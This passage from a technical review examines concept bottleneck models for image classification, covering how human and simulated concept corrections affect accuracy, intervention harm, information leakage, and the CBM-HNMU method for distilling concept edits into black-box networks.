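*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a more extreme example. The model writes a caption for an image, and a text classifier picks the label from the caption. To simulate a human correction, the researchers took images from the 20 classes with the most errors and added the top-ranked concept of each image's true class to its caption. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers and from 62.3% to 75.2% on a set of small everyday pictures. The researchers present this as evidence that the concepts work as intended. But choosing the concept required knowing the correct label, not looking at the image. The gain shows that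 the classifier responds to a good hint, but a classifier that relied on shortcuts could respond just as well.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model builds on CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The model turns the image and each candidate label into lists of concept strengths. For each label, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the five largest products, then predicts the label with the highest total. To correct an image's concepts, Shi and colleagues add a fixed amount to the strength of every concept that the reference labels mark as present. They did this for all 50,000 test images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

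| Edit to the image's concepts | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74% | – | – |
| Small addition | 87.06% | 41.08% | 2.67% |
| Twice as large | 84.69% | 51.06% | 7.80% |
| Four times as large | 77.26% | 52.81% | 17.28% |
| All values overwritten with the labels | 49.41% | 45.71% | 49.76% |

The small addition fixed about 3,750 errors and created about 1,090 new ones. A control edit shows that the gain depends on which concepts are boosted. When Shi and colleagues scrambled which concept each label referred to, the same addition left accuracy at 81.08%, slightly below where it had started. The contrast was greater on the bird photographs, where the real labels raised accuracy from 76.46% to 83.16% and the scrambled ones lowered it to 53.54%.

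The test in the last row is the closest to Koh and colleagues' original, and it went badly. Overwriting discards the strength of each concept and sets every unlabelled concept to zero, even though many of those concepts are present. In a small human audit of concepts that the model rated highly but the labelling process had never checked, people could see 72.9% of those sampled.

That labelling process is also the main reason for caution about the gain. Shi and colleagues report using an object detector to search each training image only for the concepts that a language model had listed for the image's correct class, and they seem to have labelled the test images the same way. A photograph of a barbershop can then get the label "barber pole" but never a label that appears only on the list for "bakery", even if the photograph shows that object. The edit therefore carries information about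 the correct class as well as about the image.

In one of their diagnostic experiments, they deleted from each image's representation every concept that was not on the correct class's list, without using any information about what was in the picture. Accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, nearly as much as with the small addition. The effect depended on training. In a version that treated unchecked concepts as unknown rather than absent, the same deletion lowered accuracy from 81.44% to 80.86%. Still, most of the headline gain could come from the lists. Scrambling the labels can't test this, because it destroys both the information from the lists and the information about the picture. A better control would run the detector on every concept in the vocabulary, whatever the class.

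Shi and colleagues also tried editing how strongly the model associates concepts with labels. Unlike corrections to single images, these edits change the rule the model applies to every image. The model tended to answer "barbershop" for pictures of barber chairs, partly because it associated "a customer" more strongly with the shop than with the chair. The researchers traced this difference to the language model that had supplied the associations, and made the two associations equally strong. In a sample of 100 images, this fixed five errors and created two, which is a very small improvement.

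### When people make the corrections

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) replaced the program that looks up the answers with people, who can get tired, misread a photograph or change a value just to see what happens.

In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and judged whether each showed melanoma or a harmless growth. To help them, a bottleneck model displayed its own label, which was correct for 70% of the photographs. It also displayed its values for 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", with a slider for changing each one. Seven of the 12 used the sliders, making 93 changes. The concept values generally stayed as accurate or became more accurate, but the model's labels mostly did not improve and sometimes got worse. Only 14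 of the changes altered the label. On the photographs where doctors intervened, the model's label matched the doctor's 65.6% of the time both before and after the changes.

The second study had 104 participants, mostly university staff and students, who played Blackjack with advice from a model. The model's concepts described the cards, such as the player's total. Some participants had a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. Others had one that Furby and colleagues had deliberately made worse, which recommended the best move 81.3% of the time. Of the 52 people who could change the concepts, 23 did. Their changes maintained or raised the accuracy of the worse model. The better model's accuracy fell, slightly at first and then sharply as people changed more concepts, although the estimates are very uncertain.

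The fall is weaker evidence against correcting concepts than it seems. The better model already had 99.8% of its concept values right, so nearly any change would introduce an error. Many changes also weren't attempts at correction. Furby and colleagues classify 160 of the 243 changes in the Blackjack study as adjustments, which include people trying out values to see how the model responds. Trying out values is a sensible way to learn about a model, but it makes the model's accuracy after the changes a poor measure of what true corrections do.

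The doctors' result is harder to dismiss, because their changes did tend to improve the concept values. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model and the doctors did not use the same concepts to decide. If so, the failed corrections revealed something about the model's reasoning without correcting it. The result could also be due to chance, because the study had so few doctors and photographs.

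Intervening did not clearly improve the participants' own decisions. Doctors who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. In Blackjack, seeing the concepts improved people's play, but those who changed them did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, criticise these studies for having small groups, lacking a comparable unaided group, and using sliders for concepts that are either present or absent. Their two studies had 705 participants in total. Each person classified ten items, either alone, with the model's label, with its label and six concepts, or with concepts they could switch on and off. The model was right about eight of the ten.

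In the first study, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, from concepts such as "time pressure". They were right 76% of the time alone, 81% with the label, and 83% with the concepts, whether or not they could change them. Answers were no more accurate when participants had changed a concept (82%) than when they hadn't (83%). In the second study, people told two species of sparrow apart, using features such as a striped chest. Accuracy was 73% alone, 79% with the label, 82% with the concepts, and 83% with concepts that people could change. Participants were more accurate on items where they changed a concept (88%) than on items where they didn't (79%).

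The quality of the corrections may explain part of the difference. In the email study, participants changed 22% of the concept values that were wrong according to the dataset and 9% of those that were right. At these rates, people fix more errors than they introduce only if more than about 29% of the values are wrong to begin with. For the sparrows, the rates were 33% and 5%, so the threshold is about 13%.

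The average number of changes per person allows a rough estimate of the outcome, assuming that nobody changed the same value twice. Out of 60 values, the typical participant in the email study would have mended two or three and spoiled four or five. In the sparrow study they would have mended nearly eight and spoiled about two. (Whether an email conveys "time pressure" is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the spoiled values may have been reasonable disagreements with the dataset.)

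However, in both studies, about a third of the people who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than with the label alone. The remaining participants may simply have been more motivated, although excluding the same kind of people made no difference in the email study. These figures also describe the participants' answers, not the model's, and someone who checks a sparrow's chest carefully enough to correct the model may well identify the bird without the model's help.

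People can also be unsure, and a yes-or-no correction hides this. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, asked 89 people to each describe two bird photographs using probabilities, for example 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. They collected 4,984 judgements, covering 28 groups of attributes per photograph. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, though a few people's were very poor. On average, people gave unlikely attributes too low a probability and likely ones too high a probability, and their most common answers were 0 and 100. Some attributes were impossible to know, such as the shape of a tail outside the picture.

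Collins and colleagues then entered these probabilities into bottleneck-style models in place of the true values. Some corrections fixed wrong predictions, but others made correct predictions wrong, partly because the models had been trained only on concept labels of 0 or 1. In the original bird data, annotators had marked some answers "probably", and the models' accuracy could depend heavily on which number the researchers substituted for that word. Training on uncertain concept labels made the models more robust to uncertain corrections but did not solve the problem, and in simulations, too much uncertainty in the training labels made the models worse.

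## Why can a true correction make a prediction worse?

Some models become less accurate when they receive true concept values, and this can happen even if the rule they apply to those values is right. Suppose a model predicts two concepts, a and b, each 0 or 1. It computes

score = 2a − 2b + 0.5

and answers "yes" when the score is above zero. For one image the true values are a = 0 and b = 0, and the right answer is "yes". The model wrongly predicts 1 for both. The two errors cancel, so the score is 0.5 and the answer is right. If a user corrects only a, the score falls to −1.5 and the answer becomes "no". Correcting b as well brings back the 0.5 and the right answer.

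The prediction gets worse because of the error that remains in b, even though the user's correction is true and the weights don't need to change. Errors like these may well occur together, for instance when one shadow on an X-ray looks like two different signs of disease.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "intervention harm" for true corrections that make predictions worse on average. The paper measures this harm as the average loss after someone sets a chosen group of concepts to their true values, minus the average loss with no corrections. This is essentially Laguna and colleagues' intervenability with the sign reversed. Endpoint harm remains after someone has corrected every concept, while partial harm arises when only some have been corrected. The image above has partial harm but no endpoint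 harm. Partial harm matters more in practice, because a model may have hundreds of concepts and few users will check them all.

### Values that carry more than their concept

A correction can also do harm by erasing information. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of crows and blackbirds, all with black wings, so that wing colour can't be used to distinguish the species. But the model's value for "black wings" can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the model might learn to assign 0.9 to crows and 0.8 to blackbirds. Its last stage can then answer "crow" whenever the value is above 0.85 and always be right. If a user confirms that the wings are black, the value is replaced with 1 and the model classifies every blackbird as a crow, which reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%.

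This extra content is leakage. Its definition uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Learning the result of a fair coin toss, for example, removes one bit of uncertainty. Write Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for the model's representation of it, and Y for the label. Espinosa Zarlenga sets out two forms:

- Leakage from the label: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the representation reveals more about the label than the concept does.
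- Leakage between concepts: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the representation of one concept reveals more about another than the first concept itself does.

In the bird example, the true wing colour gives 0 bits of information about the species and the model's value gives 1 bit, so replacing the model's value with the true colour loses that bit.

Concern about leakage goes back to at least 2021. That year, as Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Mahinpei and colleagues showed that concept values between 0 and 1 can let the last stage pick up information about other concepts or the label. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, from the same year, found that training the two stages separately came closest to the intended behaviour, while training them together or in sequence tended to put extra information into the concepts.

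Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the training objective, which rewards each part of the representation for predicting its concept but doesn't stop it from encoding other information. In the extreme case, the part for "black wings" could encode the whole photograph. Someone who reads that part's value therefore doesn't know what else it represents, or what else changes when they change it.

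In one test on computer-generated scenes, the label was an object's shape, and floor and wall colour were not on the concept list. A bottleneck model's representation still removed about 18% of the uncertainty about those colours, beyond what the true concepts could. It also removed about 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which had no bearing on the label.

Their remedy penalises any content in a representation that its concept doesn't predict. The strictest version eliminated the measured leakage in these scenes, but accuracy fell from 100% to 30%. On bird photographs, accuracy fell less, from 77.6% to 73.5%. Almudévar and colleagues say the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, since it shows that the predictions rely less on unlisted information. Corrections also worked better with the penalty, especially when it was weak or moderate. In ordinary bottleneck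 models, error sometimes rose as users corrected more concepts.

Reducing leakage doesn't always lower accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) limit how much information about the image reaches the concepts. All seven bird models they compared became more accurate, and one went from 70.8% to 72.7%.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because concept lists are usually incomplete. A list is incomplete when the image contains information about the label that the listed concepts do not. In symbols, this is I(Y; X | C) > 0, where Y is the label, X is the image and C is the whole list. For example, a list of concepts for recognising reptiles is incomplete if it leaves out "scales". In one experiment with only 22 bird concepts, a model with very little leakage identified 47.6%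 of the birds, while a hybrid that also had 500 unnamed numbers identified 73.3%.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency: the leftover part of the representation, R, contains everything the image reveals about the label beyond the listed concepts, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The second is localisation: the part that a correction overwrites contains everything a concept reveals about the label. The crow model fails this test of separation because its extra bit is in the number that the user replaces.

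To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures the label error when every concept is set to its true value. The hybrid trained with this term improved when its concepts were corrected. It also seemed to use the concepts much as the low-leakage model did. Of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average. Two low-leakage models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared 2.0 with the low-leakage model.

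This is decent evidence that the hybrid gives the named concepts sensible weights, but it is little evidence about the 500 unnamed numbers, which presumably account for most of the 26 extra points of accuracy. Many small weights can together affect a prediction more than five large ones, and in a medical model one of those numbers could represent the hospital tag. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that networks take such shortcuts but treats them as a general problem, not one specific to leakage. That may be right, but a doctor would still need to know whether the tag affects the prediction.

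### Leftover information that depends on the mistake

Espinosa Zarlenga noted that the two conditions describe the representation, not how the last stage uses it, so they can't guarantee that corrections help. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then proved that corrections can do unlimited harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency comes arbitrarily close to holding exactly.

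Their construction is easiest to follow with numbers. A model has to predict

Y = C + 10U

where C is a listed concept and U is an unlisted one, each 0 or 1 with equal probability and independent of the other. The model's value for the concept, Ĉ, is wrong 1% of the time. Its leftover part, Z, does not store U directly. It stores whether U differs from Ĉ: 0 if they are the same, 1 if they differ. The last stage compares Z with the concept value it receives, works out U, and computes the answer.

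Suppose C = 1 and U = 0, so Y = 1, but the model wrongly sets Ĉ to 0. Z is then 0 because U and Ĉ are equal. The last stage therefore computes U as 0 and predicts 0, which is off by 1. When a user corrects the concept to 1, Z stays at 0, which still indicates that U equals the concept. The last stage now computes U as 1 and predicts 11, which is off by 10. Over all cases, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1.

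Z falls short of full sufficiency by only about 0.08 bits out of 1, and the shortfall approaches zero as errors in the concept become rarer. Increasing the 10 increases the harm without limit.

Such a code is contrived, and the theorem doesn't show that training produces one. To test trained models, Verghese and colleagues drew up 80 lists of 50 bird attributes, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Harm tended to be greater when a list left more of the task unexplained. Training with Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term removed the endpoint harm, lowering it from 0.0198 to −0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, the average loss still rose above its starting level at some point before the end.

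They therefore added a second term, a monotonic penalty, which applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss on a training example. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the largest partial harm from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy barely changed, at 78.1% compared with 78.2%.

The 91.2% figure makes the harm seem larger than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the average loss ever rises by more than a hundred-millionth. Even the largest rises were tiny compared with a starting loss of roughly 0.7 in similar models.

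### Less harm can mean less help

In November 2026, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, questioned whether lower harm is the right goal. They measure loss as minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.693. They then split the effect of corrections into two parts:

corrected loss = starting loss + harm − useful gain

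Harm here is the average of the increases in loss, with each decrease counted as zero, and useful gain is the average of the decreases. (Verghese and colleagues' measure is the net change, so a model can have negative harm on their definition but not on this one.)

Suppose half of a group of patients are ill, and 80% of the ill but only 20% of the healthy have a fever. A model that has no information about a patient gives a 50% probability of illness. When someone enters the true value for "fever", the best the model can do is move to 80% if the patient has a fever and 20% if not. This makes the prediction better for four patients in five and worse for the rest, such as an ill patient who has no fever. The table shows what happens if the model responds fully, half as strongly (on the log-odds scale), or not at all.

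| Response to the fever | Harm | Useful gain | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.183 | 0.376 | 0.500 |
| Half | 0.081 | 0.230 | 0.544 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |

True corrections do the most harm to the predictions of the best of the three models, and none to those of the useless one. Some harm is unavoidable here even for a perfect reasoner, because a true fact is sometimes evidence for the wrong answer.

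Lai and colleagues found this pattern in models that classify breast lesions on ultrasound images as benign or malignant. The concepts were six descriptions that radiologists use, such as the lesion's shape and margin. Mean-case training minimised the average loss over the possible sets of corrections to each image, and worst-case training minimised the largest loss. To compare only the responses to corrections, the researchers added each model's response to the mean-case model's starting prediction. They trained on all seven combinations of three image collections and tested on each collection, which gave 21 comparisons.

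In all 21, worst-case training reduced the harm but reduced the useful gain by more, so the corrected loss was higher. These are the results for models trained and tested on the same collection:

| Collection | Harm, mean-case | Harm, worst-case | Gain, mean-case | Gain, worst-case | Rise in corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private250 | 0.0216 | 0.0135 | 0.0427 | 0.0254 | 0.0092 |
| BUSI647 | 0.0553 | 0.0351 | 0.1129 | 0.0739 | 0.0188 |
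| BUS-BRA | 0.1013 | 0.0622 | 0.2187 | 0.1456 | 0.0340 |

Choosing the model whose corrections did less harm would usually have meant choosing the less helpful one. On BUS-BRA, choosing by harm instead of by loss meant that corrections fixed fewer wrong predictions (a drop of 2.6% of all cases) and made fewer right ones wrong (a drop of only 0.7% of all cases).

The 21 comparisons share images and models, so they are much weaker evidence than 21 separate studies. The models were also poor at predicting concepts. On BUS-BRA, they did worse on every description than always guessing the most common value. Among cases where the mean-case model had most of the descriptions right, the two kinds of training showed no clear difference in corrected loss. A separate test on 146 reserved cases found a difference in the same direction as the main result, but was also compatible with no difference. Comparing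 the models from the same starting prediction shows which response to a correction is more useful from that point, but doesn't establish which model a hospital should buy.

### A worse start and a weaker response

Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with 80 new lists of attributes. The monotonic penalty again reduced partial harm on all 80. But the loss itself, which Verghese and colleagues had not reported, was higher with the penalty on all 80 lists, whether users had corrected none, some or all of the concepts.

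The penalised models' loss rose less during correction mostly because it started higher. After calibration of the models' confidence, the average loss rose by at most about 0.0042 in the unpenalised models and at most 0.0003 in the penalised ones. But the penalised models started with a loss 0.0049 higher, at about the other models' peak. This difference is small, equivalent to a relative drop of about half a percent in the probability given to the right species, and it barely affects accuracy, but it is larger than the rise in loss that the penalty prevented.

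The penalty also weakened the response to corrections. When the last stage is linear, correcting concept j from its predicted value qⱼ to its true value cⱼ changes the label scores by

β(cⱼ − qⱼ)wⱼ

where wⱼ is the list of weights from that concept to the labels. Normally β is 1. Setting it to 0.5 halves the response, and setting it to 0 makes the model ignore the correction.

Lai and colleagues kept the starting predictions fixed and trained only the weights that determine the response, with and without the penalty. The penalty reduced the harm of a single correction to 8.5% of its unpenalised level and the useful gain to 9.3%. The researchers then rescaled both versions until each did the same harm on validation images. On the test images, the two versions had almost the same average harm, gain and loss, so turning down the response had reproduced the penalty's average effect. In the main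 comparison, the differences were below 0.00004, compared with a useful gain of about 0.0019.

In fully trained models too, multiplying the unpenalised models' responses by a single number, typically 0.13, reduced their largest partial harm to the level of the penalised models. The scaled models also had lower loss than the penalised models before, during and after correction. The penalised models' one remaining advantage was that fewer correction orders passed through a harmful stage (45%, compared with 61%).

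The match holds only for averages. In the fixed-start experiment, which used one scale factor per concept, 12% of corrections helped under one version and harmed under the other. Scaling also doesn't fully explain the ultrasound results, because the mean-case models still had lower loss in several comparisons after both kinds of model had been set to do equal harm.

The penalty on harmful corrections also removes much of the benefit of helpful ones. Lai and colleagues suggest that this happens because the penalty applies whenever a correction raises the loss on a single example, as it does for the ill patient without a fever. The aim is to stop only corrections that raise the average loss. In the penalised bird models, 83% of the remaining penalty on training images came from corrections that lowered the average loss. In a simulation where every correction helped on average, a strong enough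 penalty produced a model that did not use its concepts at all.

Gentler methods did better. A penalty at 1% of the original strength achieved 10% of the original reduction in harm, and one at 3% achieved 28%, both without raising the loss during correction. Training directly on the loss after partial corrections didn't reduce harm at all, but it lowered that loss by 0.005 to 0.007, and a lower loss is arguably what a user would want.

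### What a good intervention curve shows

Researchers often summarise these tests with an intervention curve, which plots accuracy or error against the number of corrected concepts. A model that ignored its concepts would have a flat curve. If accuracy rises as more concepts are corrected, the model's answers depend on the concept values, and the corrections improve those answers on average.

But the curve describes what the model does with the values a user enters, which may differ from what it does with its own. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network to predict the right label with 22 of its inner numbers replaced by true concept values. The network ended up with a good intervention curve, even though the training never penalised it for getting those numbers wrong by itself. Its own numbers were only a rough guide to the concepts. A picture with the concept scored higher than one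 without it about 81% of the time, compared with 94% for the hybrid.

The slope can also mislead. A model whose accuracy rises from 60% to 90% with correction has a steeper curve than one that rises from 80% to 90%, but it is no more accurate on fully corrected cases and much less accurate on uncorrected ones. The loss at each point on the curve is therefore more informative than the improvement.

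A dip in the accuracy curve doesn't prove bad reasoning either. The model with two cancelling errors has a correct rule, but its accuracy falls after the first correction and recovers after the second. The crow model had been telling the birds apart by something other than wing colour, so its accuracy is 50% after its only concept is corrected, and there are no other concepts to correct.

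## Can a concept edit be written permanently into a black-box model?

Correcting a concept's value helps with only one image, so a permanent edit has to change the model's parameters. A black-box model lacks the concept weights that a user can set to zero in a bottleneck model.

CBM-HNMU, the method of Xiong and colleagues, gets around this by editing a small concept model that imitates the network, then training the network to reproduce the edited model's outputs. This training is called distillation, with the concept model as the teacher and the network as the student.

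### How the edit gets into the network

The network first learns from a training set. Every later step uses a separate validation set, and the result is measured on a third set, the test set.

1. Choose the classes. The method counts how often the network mistakes one class for another and selects the worst cases. For one network and a collection of flower photographs, these were petunia, camellia, mallow, hibiscus and morning glory.

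2. Extract visual parts. This step comes from *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022). CRAFT cuts images into crops and puts the network's representations of the crops into a matrix A. It then looks for two matrices without negative entries, U and V, that minimise

   ½‖A − UVᵀ‖²

Each column of V is a direction that stands for a recurring part, such as a type of petal, and U records how much of each part a crop contains.

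3. Score the parts against phrases. A language model, GPT-3.5, writes a list of phrases such as "oval petals". CLIP then measures how well each phrase matches the pictures of the parts. With n parts, the image's score for phrase j is

   Sⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ E_img(partₖ) · E_text(phraseⱼ)

   where E_img and E_text are CLIP's representations of pictures and text.

4. Fit a concept model. It gives each confused class c the score P_c = Σⱼ w_cj Sⱼ. Training adjusts the weights w to bring these scores close to the network's own.

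5. Rank the phrases and delete the worst. For an image of class y that the concept model assigns to the wrong class y*, phrase j gets two marks:

   harm to the true class = −Sⱼ² w_yj
   help to the false class = Sⱼ² w_y*j

Xiong and colleagues express these marks with a derivative, which for a linear model gives the same values up to a positive factor. The method adds up the marks over the validation images, takes the phrases at the top of each list, and sets their weights for that class to zero.

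6. Distil the edited model into the network. For the classes outside the confused group, the teacher keeps the original network's probabilities. The confused classes keep their original total, r, but the edited concept model decides how to divide it:

   r × softmax(P/2)

Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and dividing the scores by 2 makes the probabilities more even. The network then trains on the validation images for ten rounds to match the teacher.

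A language model writes the phrases, and a formula uses the correct labels to pick which ones to delete, without a person judging which concepts are misleading. The formula can also penalise concepts that the model uses correctly. Suppose all the camellias in the data are pink, so "yellow petals" rightly has a negative weight for camellia. CLIP typically gives a phrase some positive score even when it fits the picture badly, so the formula marks "yellow petals" as harmful to camellia. This happens even for camellias that the model classifies correctly, because the first mark covers every validation image of the class.

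### The gains in accuracy

Xiong and colleagues tested three networks on five image datasets and three more on three of those datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small pictures of everyday things in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. The table shows test accuracy in percent before and after the edit.

| Network | Flowers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50 | 94.28 → 95.36 | 80.92 → 83.56 | 73.58 → 73.92 | 62.41 → 62.67 | 64.63 → 64.94 |
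| ViT-Small | 97.24 → 98.20 | 91.51 → 92.84 | 81.26 → 82.43 | 74.75 → 75.39 | 69.88 → 70.94 |
| GCViT | 93.58 → 95.20 | 80.20 → 80.97 | 72.38 → 72.55 | 76.99 → 77.64 | 69.81 → 71.41 |
| ResNeXt26 | 88.47 → 90.85 | – | – | 59.32 → 59.60 | 64.27 → 64.72 |
| BotNet26 | 89.20 → 91.30 | – | – | 56.89 → 57.09 | 53.70 → 54.51 |
| RexNet100 | 90.26 → 90.77 | – | – | 55.40 → 57.39 | 52.60 → 52.98 |

Accuracy rose in all 24 cases, by at most 2.64 points (NFResNet50 on CIFAR-10) and by less than 0.8 points in half of them. These gains are small, but rebuilding a network around concepts usually makes it less accurate. With NFResNet50, an ordinary bottleneck model was 1.7 points worse than the network on flowers and about 8 points worse on birds and aircraft. CBM-HNMU has the advantage of providing a description in words without this loss of accuracy.

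The gains may be somewhat too high. In their supplement, Xiong and colleagues recommend deleting between 10 and 100 concepts and say they used the best number from several experiments, but they don't say which images they used to choose it. If they chose it by its results on the test images, part of each gain is due to chance.

Editing more classes doesn't give a larger gain. Results were fairly stable when the confused group made up less than a quarter of all classes. When it included every class, the concept model imitated the network much less accurately and the improvement shrank.

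### Random deletions also helped

Xiong and colleagues also ran a control edit in which they deleted concepts at random and did everything else in the same way. Subtracting the original accuracies gives these gains, in percentage points:

| Network and images | Random concepts | Chosen concepts |
|---|---|---|
| NFResNet50, flowers | 0.44 | 1.08 |
| NFResNet50, birds | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| NFResNet50, aircraft | 0.12 | 0.31 |
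| ViT-Small, flowers | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| ViT-Small, birds | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| ViT-Small, aircraft | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Xiong and colleagues conclude that random deletion performs poorly. It does do worse than their method in all six cases, which is good evidence that the choice of concepts matters. But it also does better than no edit in all six cases, and its average gain is about 42% of the method's. Without the last pair, ViT-Small on aircraft, the share is 53%. (Random cues have improved models that answer questions about pictures, too.)

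By contrast, scrambled concepts lowered accuracy in the control that Shi and colleagues ran on their bottleneck model. Their edit involved no further training, whereas CBM-HNMU retrains the network after every edit, and the retraining may be why random deletions look useful.

The remaining 0.42 points depend on which concepts the method deletes, but not necessarily on what the phrases mean. Unlike the random control, the method uses correct labels to find weights associated with errors, and deleting those weights might well improve accuracy whatever the phrases were. If the list named kitchen utensils instead of flower features, CLIP would still score every phrase, and the formula would still find the ones associated with errors. Running the whole method on an irrelevant list like this would show how much of the gain requires meaningful concepts.

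### Repairs the teacher could not have taught

Xiong and colleagues counted the flower images that went from wrong to right in three networks: 34 for NFResNet50, 59 for BotNet26 and 51 for GCViT, 144 in total. In 92 of these, the old answer or the new one was in the confused group. In the other 52, the answer changed from one class outside the group to another.

The teacher could not have corrected those 52. Outside the confused group, its probabilities are copied from the original network, so wherever the original ranked the wrong class first, the teacher does too. The retrained network therefore did not make these corrections by copying a corrected use of concepts. The edit may still have contributed, because all classes share most of the network's parameters, so new targets for petunias can shift the results for other flowers.

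In 78 of the 92 linked repairs, the network stopped predicting a confused class; it started predicting one in only 14. By the paper's definitions, all 28 linked repairs in GCViT moved an image out of the confused group. So none of those 28 resolved a confusion between two of the selected classes, which is the kind of error the method is meant to find.

The teacher's design suggests an explanation that has nothing to do with concepts. Suppose the original network sees a photograph of a rose and gives petunia 40%, rose 35%, camellia 10% and other flowers 15%, so it answers "petunia". Suppose also that the concept model imitates the network perfectly and nobody deletes anything. Petunia and camellia make up the confused group, which totals 50%. Dividing the scores by 2 changes the ratio of petunia to camellia from 4:1 to 2:1. The teacher keeps the group's total at 50%, which gives petunia 33%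 and camellia 17%. Rose stays at 35%, so the teacher answers "rose".

That teacher would correct the network's answer for the image without any concept edit. It would also make the network less likely to answer "petunia" in general. This could raise accuracy if the network gave that answer too often, but the network would also label as roses some petunias it had previously identified correctly. The effect would resemble adding a constant to the toy classifier's score, which fixed some answers without removing the bad reason.

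The supplement contains another hint that the concept edit doesn't fully explain the network's improvement. For NFResNet50 on flowers, deleting the chosen concepts improved the concept model by only 0.12 points, while the network gained 1.08. On birds, the concept model gained 0.80 points and the network 0.26. A larger improvement in the concept model, which acts as the teacher, did not reliably produce a larger one in the network, its student. The comparison is rough because the supplement doesn't specify which images the concept model's figures cover.

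### Four missing checks

The most useful missing control is distillation from the unedited concept model, which would measure the combined effect of the extra training and the evened-out probabilities. Random deletion is a partial substitute, but it presumably removes good weights along with bad ones, so it may underestimate the gain from distilling the unedited model. For example, if that gain were 0.5 points, the edit would account for only 0.22 of the average 0.72-point gain.

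Another simple comparison would be to fine-tune the original network on the validation set, since the edited network has trained on images that the original never saw. The distillation loss doesn't use the labels of those images, but the labels still affect the result through the choice of concepts. A developer with a labelled validation set could fine-tune on it directly, and the paper doesn't show that CBM-HNMU would do better.

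Xiong and colleagues also don't count new errors, the predictions that were right before the edit and wrong after it. They report that accuracy on the unedited classes stayed stable or rose slightly, which makes widespread damage there unlikely. But a class's accuracy can stay the same while some predictions become right and others become wrong. Readers can't calculate the new errors from the number of repairs, because the paper doesn't give the size of its test sets. If the flower test set had 2,000 images, GCViT's gain of 1.62 points would be about 32 images, and 51 repairs would imply about 19 new errors.

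Finally, the test images come from the same collections as the training images, so any misleading link between a concept and a class is still present in every test.

### Do the phrases describe the network?

The method describes the network in phrases, using CLIP to score how well each phrase fits. The network affects these scores only by determining which parts CRAFT extracts, because CLIP scores the pictures of those parts without using the network's representation. If two networks led CRAFT to the same pictures, they would get the same concept scores even if one responded to the colour of a petal and the other to its edge.

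Suppose a network recognises a flower by its ragged petals, which are also pink. CLIP might score "pink petals" high and "ragged petals" low. The concept model would then put a large weight on pink, because pink predicts the network's answer. It could predict the network's answers very accurately even though the network doesn't use colour.

Fel and colleagues were aware of a related danger. They warn that concepts which make sense to people may not be the ones a model uses, and they add a measure of importance for this reason. They randomly turn down the amount of each part in the representation and see how the output Y varies. The total Sobol index of part i is

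E[Var(Y | all other parts fixed)] / Var(Y)

so a part that never affects the output gets 0. In tests on over 100,000 images, this measure identified influential parts better than TCAV did. However, CBM-HNMU doesn't use it to weight the parts when it scores the phrases. The formula for Sⱼ is a plain average, in which a part with almost no effect on the network counts as much as a decisive one.

Xiong and colleagues use the index to compare the network before and after the edit. In their sword-lily example, the importance of the flower's centre fell from 0.11 to 0.05. This is more direct evidence about the network than the phrase scores are. But the index is a ratio, so it can fall because other parts now cause more variation, even if the centre's effect hasn't changed.

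Fel and colleagues got mixed results when they tested CRAFT's explanations with people, who learned from examples how a classifier behaved and then predicted its answers to new images. For a classifier of huskies and wolves, people who saw the explanations were right about 94% of the time, compared with 62% for people who saw none. For kit foxes and red foxes, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the explanations did not help. The fox test is closer to the task in CBM-HNMU, which selects classes that are hard to tell apart.

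Xiong and colleagues defend their approach by noting that the concept model's accuracy on each confused class generally follows the network's. This shows that the concept model imitates the network's successes and failures fairly well, but not that it relies on the same features. They acknowledge that extracted concepts may connect poorly to the images and that language models can produce abstract phrases that are hard to match to anything visible. They suggest a different extraction method for the first problem and checking the phrases by hand for the second.

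### Covering the concept in the picture

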